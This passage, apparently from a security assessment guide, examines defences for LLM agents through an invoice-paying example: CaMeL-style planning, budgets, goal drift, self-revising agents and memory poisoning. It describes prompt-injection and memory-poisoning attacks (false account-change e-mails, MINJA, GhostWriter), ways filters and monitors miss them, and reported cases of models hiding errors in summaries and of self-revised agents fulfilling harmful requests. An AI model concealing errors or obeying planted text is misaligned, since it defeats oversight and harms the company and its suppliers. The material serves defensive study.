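*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the full set of tasks. With no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 per cent), compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the step-by-step loop. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison using an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, so a well-tuned CaMeL may complete more tasks.

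Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks and measured the effect of the policies separately from that of the rest of the design. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5 per cent) with each of two models, and no attack succeeded in any finished run. With the policies off, it completed 32 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and attacks succeeded in five of 622 finished attack runs. In this test, the policies prevented few additional attacks and reduced the number of completed runs by almost half.

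The policies may still be worthwhile for a company that pays invoices. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so planning first is usually enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls that the attacker needs. The attack with the false account number is of this second kind, because paying an invoice requires the payment tool anyway.

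Planning first also failed in two of the supposedly easy cases, where the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for calling each tool, so the file's text still determined every action even though the program's form was fixed.

Labels cannot stop some attacks. Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, one of them in a task where the user asked the agent to pay whatever a document said. CaMeL's designers exclude that case from the threats they try to stop. Garby and colleagues found the same weakness in their own agent, Randori, where it accounted for both of the attacks that succeeded in 1,296 runs. Invoices say whom to pay and how much, so this exclusion covers much of the company's business, and the supplier list matters more than the planner for those payments.

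CaMeL's interpreter can fail too. Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes lost track of labels, for example when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a proof checker, and proved that labels follow the data through every program it can run. Randori, which runs on this interpreter, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Randori can use an untrusted value if the plan explicitly endorses that value before the agent reads any outside text. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the number of runs completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30.

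### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeLoT checks the program before the first tool call. It converts the program into a map of possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule about order, such as "no payment before the comparison with the warehouse". If it finds one, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. This avoids discovering the fault halfway through a run. CaMeLoT simplifies loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. It leaves rules about actual values to CaMeL's checks during the run.

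Peters-Gill and colleagues examined agents that delegate work to other agents. In their demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a notification agent. All three used CaMeL with its policies off. An instruction hidden in the database reached the notification agent as part of its request. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the notification agent had built its plan from this hostile text, so it e-mailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

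Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On an AgentDojo variant with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average across five models without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

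Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent can't predict whether a cookie notice will appear or a program will already be open, so its plan has to cover many possibilities. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of 109 tasks, or 28 per cent. A company that pays invoices can't use the best of five attempts unless it can identify the right one before any money moves.

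All three successors are research systems, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### Limits on steps, time and spending

Dehghantanha lists three ways for a planning loop to end: the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The first and last usually depend on the model's output, so hostile text may prevent both. A budget in the harness stops the loop whatever the model writes. It also protects against what Dehghantanha calls "denial of cash", an attack meant only to run up the company's bill.

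An agent needs limits on its total activity as well as on each task. Suppose a normal invoice takes eight model calls and the company allows 20. A month of 2,000 invoices normally needs 16,000 calls, but the limit on each invoice permits 40,000, so the company also needs a monthly limit. Similarly, 20 payments of €4,900 would send out €98,000 without any of them breaking the €5,000 limit. A daily limit on total payments would catch this. A time limit would stop other problems, such as a reconciliation script that runs all weekend but counts as a single step.

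Tight step limits reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Foerster and colleagues gave an unprotected Claude agent 15 steps per task to save time and money. The agent completed 37.7 per cent of tasks, compared with a published figure of 58.1 per cent with 50 steps, and they attribute the gap mainly to the lower limit. The invoice company could use its own logs to set a limit somewhat above what its most complicated genuine invoices need, and send any invoice that exceeds it to a clerk.

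Retries need their own limit. Garby and colleagues point out that the loop CaMeL uses to rerun failed programs is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret piece by piece. The harness should also count retries and helper agents towards the original task's budget, so that an agent can't get a new budget by starting again.

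### Drift in long tasks

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the original aim, often without any single step that looks wrong. Suppose the company asks the agent to clear a backlog of 300 invoices that don't match their contracts. On Monday it accepts a difference of 1 per cent as rounding. By Thursday it accepts 4 per cent, because the session contains dozens of its own earlier decisions to let small differences pass. The standing instructions haven't changed, but they are now a small part of the model's input.

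This can happen without an attacker, though one could contribute by sending a series of slightly inflated invoices. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM agents security duality* that persistent context and long chains of steps can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

A fixed plan prevents new steps from being added, but the work can still depart from the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues found cases in which a helper agent could not retrieve data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The main program, written before the data arrived, continued as if it had received what it requested. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by checking this year's invoice against last year's contract.

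There is little good evidence on how common drift is. Ling and colleagues find that existing benchmarks under-represent long tasks, so a good score on AgentDojo is a poor guide to how an agent will handle the 300th invoice of a session. The invoice company can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each invoice and setting the permitted price difference in code. It would still have to monitor what the agent carries over in memory.

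### The case for open-ended planning

The pallet invoice shows why replanning can be useful. Nobody had told the agent to count pallets, and a plan written beforehand would have included the count only if the planner had thought of it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that developers often cannot list every error in advance, so agents in changing environments have to revise their plans and sometimes their policies.

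Outside text can also contain instructions that an agent should follow, such as a supplier's request to put the invoice number in the payment reference. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes such helpful instructions in a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases. Almost all of the ten defences it tested either were too insecure or blocked too much legitimate work.

Better models may still need strict planning, even when few attacks succeed without it. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They caution that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests. Better models also lose less performance when they plan first. On the maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the two strongest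 models' scores by 13.4 points, compared with an average of 21.6 for all five.

Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different tasks in mind. The invoice company could use a fixed plan for routine payments and a replanning agent for invoices whose figures disagree. The replanning agent could search contracts, query warehouse records and run scripts, but it would have no access to the payment form or outgoing mail and would report to the clerk. An attacker who took control of it could mislead the clerk, which is a real risk, but could not send money or contract prices anywhere directly. But if its report went to the payment agent as a request, the company would recreate the flaw that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated.

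### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can answer several of the questions below by running the same invoice twice, changing the e-mail the second time, and comparing the tool calls and their values in the logs.

| Question | Sign that the planner fails |
|---|---|
| What has the model read when it chooses the next step? | An irrelevant instruction in the e-mail changes which tools the agent calls |
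| Can outside text get into the request behind the plan? | Clerks paste in e-mails, or one agent passes a summary to another as an instruction |
| Which values in a payment can outside text set? | The account number on the invoice reaches the payment form without a comparison |
| Which branches depend on outside text? | A single "yes" from the model that reads the e-mail releases a payment |
| Who can make an exception to a policy? | The planner can accept an untrusted value and leave no record |
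| What stops the loop? | Only the model determines when the task is finished, or a restart resets the budget |
| How would the company notice drift? | The agent accepts larger price differences late in a session than it did at the start |
| How much work does the agent complete with every protection on? | The supplier quotes security with the policies on and task completion with them off |

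## Reflection and self-revision

The invoice agent found the missing pallet only because the harness sent back its draft payment with an instruction to check it. This kind of reflection affected one invoice. Developers also use "reflection" to mean writing down a lesson after a failed attempt, or rewriting the agent's own instructions, skills or tools. A mistake affects far more invoices when the agent saves it as a lesson, and more still when it becomes a rule.

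### From one invoice to all of them

If the model, while checking its draft, wrongly classifies one missing pallet as too minor to correct, the company makes a single overpayment of €380.

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Cassano and colleagues proposed a way for agents to learn from failure. After each attempt, the agent receives a simple score, such as pass or fail. If it failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the harness adds this to the model's input for the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same. Over 12 rounds, the method raised success on simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points. Developers still use it, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps only its last three lessons. A bad lesson is dropped once there are three newer ones, but only failures produce lessons, so it can persist while the agent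 succeeds. If the invoice agent wrote "ignore single missing pallets from this supplier", the company would lose €380 each time that supplier delivered one pallet too few.

A self-revising agent goes further by turning the lesson into a standing instruction or saving a script as a tool for later use. The rule about missing pallets would then apply to every supplier, and an attacker who can influence one such revision would not need to send more e-mails. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 monthly invoices had a shortfall of €380 each, the company would overpay by €38,000 a month.

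### A safeguard that reads hostile text

A check can catch an action that doesn't fit the task. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to pay for pallets and its draft also includes e-mailing the price list to a stranger, a second look may well catch the e-mail.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how much an explicit safety check helps. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Without a safety prompt, Qwen3-235B was the most careful of six models, refusing 7.3 per cent of the samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2.7 to 68.5 per cent. These models are now old, but the size of the change suggests that the agents could recognise many of the dangers and had not been checking for them.

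Nearly a third of the samples still got through. Once an agent has packaged such a project, a stranger's code becomes one of its own tools, and the agent has little reason to question it in later sessions.

Reflection can turn an attacker's claim into the agent's own conclusion. Suppose an attacker writes from a supplier's hacked mailbox that the supplier has a new bank account, "as confirmed with your accounts team by phone". The agent checks its draft, looks for a confirmation, finds that sentence and notes, "New account confirmed by phone." The note doesn't mention the e-mail. A filter looking for commands would find none, because the note is worded as a statement of fact. Chu warns that when a web document corrupts an agent's memory, there may be nothing unusual to detect at the time or weeks later.

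The harness can reduce this risk by giving each conclusion the label of the least trusted text it draws on, much as CaMeL does with values. For example, a clerk who reads "confirmed by phone, according to the supplier's e-mail" can see that the only evidence of the confirmation is the supplier's own e-mail.

### Agents that become less safe as they revise themselves

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents become less safe by improving themselves, with no attacker involved. The table gives three of their comparisons. The memory and workflow comparisons used a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The model weights comparison concerns an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports the figures for it.

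| What the agent revised | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons in memory, over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Its workflow, over 20 rounds | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% |
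| Model weights, through self-training | SEAgent, built on UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The workflow result is odd because the new workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions and chose one, which is a form of reflection. But the selection step favoured detailed answers, so it could pass over a harmless imitation of an attack and select a complete attack. An instruction to consider safety reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled only from 83.1 to 77.5 per cent. The effect of a check therefore depends heavily on its criteria. If the invoice agent's check covers only whether the payment form is complete, it may lead the agent to fill in an account number it should have left blank.

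Across eight models and 25 test cases, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one also behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. This figure has no baseline, so it is weaker evidence of decline than the table.

An agent's behaviour can deteriorate gradually or suddenly. In a separate self-training experiment, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An agent rated on how quickly suppliers are paid could learn an equally bad lesson.

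*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to harmful tasks after collecting lessons from harmless ones only. On a set of browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful tasks without lessons and 51 per cent with them. To check whether extra text of any kind might distract the model from its safety training, the researchers replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra description in the standing instructions, and the figure was 38 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. The increase therefore came at least mostly from the content of the lessons, since lessons from successful work describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop.

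Part of the increase arose simply because the agent had become better at finishing tasks, including harmful ones. On household tasks, 38.9 per cent of Claude's newly unsafe cases arose mainly because a lesson had fixed the format of its output. Lessons about refusing made agents safer but also led them to turn down legitimate work.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to ordinary feedback. It compared each agent with a copy that had never revised itself. The revised agents completed more tasks (47.2 per cent against 35.7), but they failed 43.9 per cent of 720 safety tests, while the unrevised copies failed none.

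That last gap, of 44 points, is much too large to use as a forecast, because Das and colleagues searched for test cases in which the revised agent failed and its unrevised copy did not. Across all the candidate cases the search generated, revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and unrevised ones failed 833 (24 per cent). This eight-point gap is a more believable estimate, although it also comes from a search designed to provoke failures.

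Tool revisions were the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for instruction revisions and 37.1 per cent for memory revisions. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. A tool that an agent wrote for supplier reports could expose bank details in the same way, and it would repeat the error in every later report.

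### Self-checking and separate checking

Self-revision can also weaken the checks meant to catch its mistakes. Das and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Sol to label the written reasoning in 480 Kimi K2.5 runs. Unrevised agents resolved 72.2 per cent of the risks that came up in their reasoning, such as a plan to disclose private data, while revised agents resolved 53.4 per cent. The share of runs in which the agent noticed an unsupported claim fell from 24.6 to 11.2 per cent.

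They then built a separate monitor. Two small classifiers pick out suspicious passages in the agent's reasoning, and GPT 5.6 Sol checks whether the danger is still present. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. This shows that a separate monitor can catch many errors that an agent has let pass, but it doesn't directly compare separate checking with self-checking, since the agents did not recheck the same 79 outputs.

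Such a monitor would be less useful to the invoice company if bad payments were rare. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 monthly invoices would lead to bad payments. At the measured rates, the monitor would catch about 14 of them and also flag about 193 good payments, so only about one flag in 15 would be correct. A clerk could review 207 flags a month, but might well start approving the flagged payments without checking them.

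The monitor caught about nine in ten harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent after changes to tools, which were the most dangerous revisions. A faulty tool can do damage even when the agent's reasoning looks sensible, so someone has to inspect the tool's code and output as well.

A company can build such a monitor only if it can read the model's raw reasoning. Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of the reasoning analysis because its provider encrypts that reasoning. A company that rents a model on those terms has to rely on the provider's monitor. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It works asynchronously, so a payment might go out before the review finishes. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

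A separate checker should read the supplier's e-mail and the proposed payment directly. If it reads only the agent's note that someone confirmed the account by phone, it will probably agree with the agent. But the e-mail also exposes the checker to the same hostile text the agent saw, so the approved supplier list is still the better check on account numbers.

### Summaries that carry instructions forward

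A session summary is a form of reflection that the agent cannot easily check for errors, because the model continues from the summary without the full record. For example, if the harness stops a reconciliation script halfway, the summary may still list the warehouse count as checked, and the model then fills in the payment form as though the count were complete.

Summaries can also preserve commands. "The supplier asks us to skip the warehouse check" may shrink to "skip the warehouse check", which reads like an instruction from the company. The command may also come from the model itself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, that models in training had sometimes put instructions to conceal errors in such summaries. Later stages of the work did not always follow those instructions.

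The company can have the harness reload the standing instructions from their original file after every summary, so that the summary never holds the only copy. The harness should also keep the full record outside the model's reach and present the summary to the model as notes drawn from mixed sources. These measures don't stop the model from following a bad instruction in the summary, but they let an investigator trace its source.

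### Which revisions an agent may make alone

According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey*, it remains an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated revisions without human input. Until someone answers it, an agent should not approve lasting changes to its own rules.

Shao and colleagues' checklist for self-revising agents includes an unalterable log of every revision, saved versions with the safe ones marked, a tested way to restore them, and safety tests before a change takes effect. Any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits goes to a person. The table below applies these ideas to the invoice agent.

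| Revision | Who decides | Condition | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a draft before acting | The agent | Every limit applies to the corrected draft too | Use a test invoice whose correction takes the payment above €5,000 and see whether the tool rejects it |
| Summarising a session | The agent | The harness keeps the full record and reloads the standing instructions | Put a harmless command in a test e-mail, force a summary and look for the command without its source |
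| Writing a lesson about a supplier | The agent for matters such as file formats; a clerk for anything that affects payment | Each lesson has a source and an expiry date | Trace a sample of lessons back to the original texts |
| Creating or changing a reusable tool | A developer | The tool has a version number and has passed a security scan | Ask for the scan and approval of the newest tool |
| Changing standing instructions | A developer, and the head of accounts for payment rules | The old and new versions have gone through the same safety tests | Compare the live text with the last approved version |
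| Changing spending limits, the checker or the log | People only | The agent has no write access | Attempt the change with the agent's credentials |

An agent can still propose changes that it is not allowed to make. The company would then keep much of the benefit of self-revision, but revisions would take somewhat longer and require a developer's time.

As in *SEABench*, the company should run the same safety cases on the agent before and after a revision, repeating each case several times because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Das and colleagues could attribute failures only to a whole series of revisions, but a company that saves every version can compare two agents that differ in a single change. It should run this comparison at every revision, because a quarterly test could miss a collapse like the one in the refund case for months.

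Restoring an old version is also more dependable than repairing a new one. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. An assessor should therefore ask the company to restore last month's agent during the visit and process a test invoice with it. The assessor should also check what the agent wrote while the bad rule was in force, because restoring the old instructions does not remove lessons the agent has already saved in the vendor's memory service.

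## Memory and knowledge stores

An attacker who gets a false entry stored in an agent's memory doesn't need to be present when the agent uses it. For example, a false note that an invoice agent saved from an e-mail can reach the model months later, when nobody remembers the e-mail.

### How a stored note reaches the model

Suppose the packaging supplier mentions in an e-mail that it now sends credit notes as separate PDFs. This information could affect a later payment in five steps:

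1. The agent writes a one-line note about it, or a memory service that monitors the session does so.
2. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers, turns the note into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The memory service keeps the list as an index entry for the note.
3. When the next invoice arrives, the service converts the new request into numbers in the same way and looks for the notes with the most similar lists.
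4. The harness copies the text of the best few notes into the model's input.
5. The model reads them along with everything else and chooses its next step.

A common measure of similarity treats the two lists as arrows and compares their directions. For lists **a** and **b**,

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |**a**| is the length of the arrow. With lists of only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a note at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A note at (4, −3) scores 0.

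The score depends on what a note is about, not on whether it is true, so two notes giving different account numbers for the same supplier would score almost the same. The model may also have no way to tell which one is correct. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a standard arrangement in which the model receives only the text of each entry, without its date or status.

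Some agents load saved memory without searching it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares HERMES, which loads its saved memory at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which retrieves memory only when the model triggers a search.

### Who writes to each store

Agents keep text in several places, and an attacker needs different access to reach each of them.

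| Store | Who writes to it | How long an entry lasts | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | The harness, from everything the agent reads | Until the session ends, unless the agent saves it | Today's e-mail and the contract it concerns |
| Persistent memory | The agent or its memory service | Across sessions, until someone removes it | Notes on each supplier |
| Saved procedures | The agent, after finishing a task; developers | Until someone replaces them | The steps for reconciling a delivery |
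| Knowledge store | Staff, who may file documents that outsiders wrote | Until someone replaces the document and its index entry | Supplier contracts |

Dash and colleagues describe four ways an agent comes to save something. The first is an instruction in a text to remember a point, and only this one depends on text that looks like a command. The agent may also be under standing instructions to save whatever seems useful, it may have to shorten a long session, or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

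Saved procedures need particular care because the agent follows them step by step. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that refines its own procedures may treat each error-free run as proof that every step is sound. If one step is malicious, the agent would then build later versions around it.

### From break-ins to ordinary questions

The early attacks required the attacker to have write access to the store. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024) adds crafted documents to a knowledge store so that a model gives wrong answers to chosen questions. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) plants records that take effect when a later request contains a chosen trigger phrase. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives AgentPoison's success rate as at least 80 per cent with less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned.

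The invoice company's contract store is open to something similar, because suppliers draft some of the contracts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists approved sources, origin labels and freshness checks among the defences for such stores. A list of approved sources wouldn't help here, because the supplier would be on it. The company could instead index only signed contracts, but the agent would then have no information about terms still under negotiation.

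*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without direct write access to it. In the paper's attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent itself to write misleading records, which later distort its answers to other users. In one test, the attacker tried to make a request for one patient's data return another patient's.

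The researchers tested MINJA on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries produced the intended record, and 76.8 per cent of the victim's later queries went wrong in the way the attacker intended. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0 per cent for patient records to 98.9 per cent for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated medical and shopping tasks fell by less than two percentage points on average, so other users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

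The invoice agent's suppliers cannot question it as users. But their e-mails all feed the same memory.

### An e-mail that becomes a fact

GhostWriter, an attack described in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, requires only an e-mail or a calendar invitation. In one scenario, much like a scam that uses a false change of bank account, an e-mail claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

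The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs with four models, after each agent had processed a simulated working week. The agents stored the false information about 98 per cent of the time and acted on it about 60 per cent of the time. They acted on it least often, 28 per cent of the time, in a design that treats memories as examples of past work rather than established facts.

A model checking the messages for prompt injection flagged 85 per cent of those phrased as orders but only 6 per cent of those phrased as descriptions or polite requests. Descriptions such as "Our account number has changed" also appear in messages from honest suppliers.

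Memory design makes a large difference to how often attacks on memory succeed. In June, Dash and colleagues published MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases that partly fills the gap Chu found in tests of attacks across sessions. They tested HERMES and OpenClaw with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES stored the attacker's content in 66.7 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3 per cent. Stored content influenced a related request in a later session 64.7 per cent of the time in HERMES and 17.4 per cent in OpenClaw.

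The category closest to a false supplier detail is a made-up fact of the kind the agent normally saves. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later influence gives a full success rate of about 27 per cent for HERMES and 0.5 per cent for OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the harness. The HERMES harness saves more freely and loads everything it has saved. However, MPBench simplifies delivery for e-mail and web pages by giving the agent the hostile text in a block already labelled as untrusted.

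### Stored rules that change the choice of tool

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied memory entries that tell an agent how to work, such as an instruction to always use a particular tool. They selected 36 real tools from each of two development frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

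With a clean memory, or one containing only harmless entries, every agent kept to the safe behaviour. With a malicious entry in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2 to 100 per cent of trials. Entries meant to change the order of steps, for example by putting a transfer before the audit it depends on, succeeded in 52.8 to 69.4 per cent of trials.

Labeling the risky tool as harmful did not help. Correcting the agent in conversation worked only until a later task retrieved the memory entry and the agent returned to the risky tool. Similarly, the invoice agent could skip the warehouse check again after a clerk tells it to stop, if "skip the warehouse check" is still in its memory.

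These rates are probably near the top of what an attacker could expect, because the agents were instructed to give stored preferences priority. However, removing that instruction lowered the success rate only to 94.4 per cent for two models and did not lower it for the third. Summarising each conversation before saving it reduced the rate to between 61 and 64 per cent. The summaries sometimes omitted the malicious rule, but the attack succeeded whenever they kept it.

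### Why a full memory sometimes protects the agent

Many of these experiments used memories that were almost empty. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent to test how legitimate entries affect the attack. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the memory was empty and 6.67 per cent of the time when six legitimate entries were already stored. Success rose again, to 38 per cent, when the agent retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three. The study was small, with only one pair of patients.

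Larger numbers of legitimate entries often gave much less protection. When Dong and colleagues increased the harmless queries from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one medical database, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on another and from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent in the shopping test. When Xu and colleagues put one malicious entry among 100 harmless ones, it still worked in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials.

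Six entries can protect an agent better than a hundred because retrieval returns a fixed number of them, so a legitimate entry helps only if it outranks the malicious one for the current request. Two of the six entries in the small study concerned the patient under attack, so they could take two of the three places. A hundred entries about other subjects would rarely outrank the malicious one. Dong and colleagues similarly attribute their one large drop to the short, similar queries in that database, which make it easier for harmless records to displace the malicious ones. The studies also used different models and kinds of entry, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

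The kind of entry matters because MINJA's records are examples for the agent to imitate, and good examples can outweigh bad ones. In the small study, Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every false record but gave no wrong answers when it retrieved three entries at a time. But a note saying that an account has changed gives the agent a reason to disregard all the older notes, so fifty notes with the correct number might do little to protect the invoice agent.

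### Attacks on live assistants

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether such attacks work on products that people use. Their attacker controls only a document or web page that a user gives to an assistant, and wants the assistant to store a false memory about that user. In 25 attacks on each product's live web interface, ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times and Kimi 22 times.

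The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their simulations, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed, but they do confirm that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. Dash and colleagues also cite reports of memory poisoning in Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

The simulations show the differences between models more clearly. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent of the false memories meant to influence later actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 per cent. With a separate memory manager, between 3 and 66 per cent of attacks succeeded at every stage, from storage to action, when the later request concerned the same subject as the false memory, and at most 5 per cent did when it concerned something else. A false note about one supplier would therefore mainly endanger payments to that supplier.

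### Controlling what the agent saves

*When Agents Remember Too Much* also presents a defence, AM-Sentry, that checks entries before the agent saves them and again before it uses them. In the strictest version, one model scores each proposed entry on seven criteria, including its source and potential for harm. A second model looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. Another check screens whatever the agent retrieves. Together, these checks reduced GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12 per cent on three models and to 20 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

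Answer quality fell only slightly, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the agent the researchers describe in most detail. The checks also add several model calls, which take time and money. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence, so the 12 per cent figure is probably too optimistic.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a defence against attackers who could adapt to it. They used an automatic method to write stricter standing instructions against saving memories from outside documents. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2 per cent of memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0 per cent, but an attack adapted to the instructions raised the share to 64.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. The instructions did not stop the models from saving what users asked them to save.

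Filters designed for prompt injection are less suitable for detecting poisoning. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 67.7 per cent of poisoning attempts, but only 42.5 per cent of those that contained no obvious command. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, which would mean only 20 false alarms a month at 2,000 e-mails. Dong and colleagues found that a filter written for one kind of attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries to a medical agent but none of 135 to a shopping agent. A more general filter flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical queries.

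A model that judges how trustworthy memory entries look can be too strict or too lenient. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 proposed entries, which left the agent without a memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of them were malicious.

Systems that save only selected facts are also vulnerable. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to get through that selection. The attack remained effective when defenders paraphrased the text or filtered out unusual wording.

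A person can approve the entries that matter most. If the invoice agent writes one note per invoice, a clerk who had to approve all 2,000 a month would soon stop reading them. If only 40 of those notes concern accounts, prices or contacts, the clerk can review just those, about two a day. The clerk should confirm a new account by phoning the number in the supplier list, since the number in the e-mail may belong to an attacker.

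### Recording where each entry came from

An attacker can control a memory entry's wording more easily than its origin. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* therefore limits trust in an entry to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content. For example, a convincing note with a content score of 0.9 from a sender with a source score of 0.2 would get 0.2. The method also applies low trust to anything the agent derives from that note.

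*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested origin records in agents running small models on users' own devices. The records cut the attack success rate from nearly 80 per cent to zero, and it stayed at zero whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. When the attacker forged the origin so that entries seemed to be the agent's own, the rate reached 30 per cent with fifteen entries.

The harness should record the text's origin based on the channel that delivered it, and the model should not be able to edit that record. The agent will give less weight to information from unfamiliar senders even when it is true, so a person may need to review a new supplier's first messages.

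A hacked mailbox is a harder problem. The e-mail came from the supplier's real address, so the origin record is accurate and the trust score is high. The company can't use origin records to check whether the new account number is genuine, but the records make it much easier to find the note afterwards.

### Separating rules from facts, and users from one another

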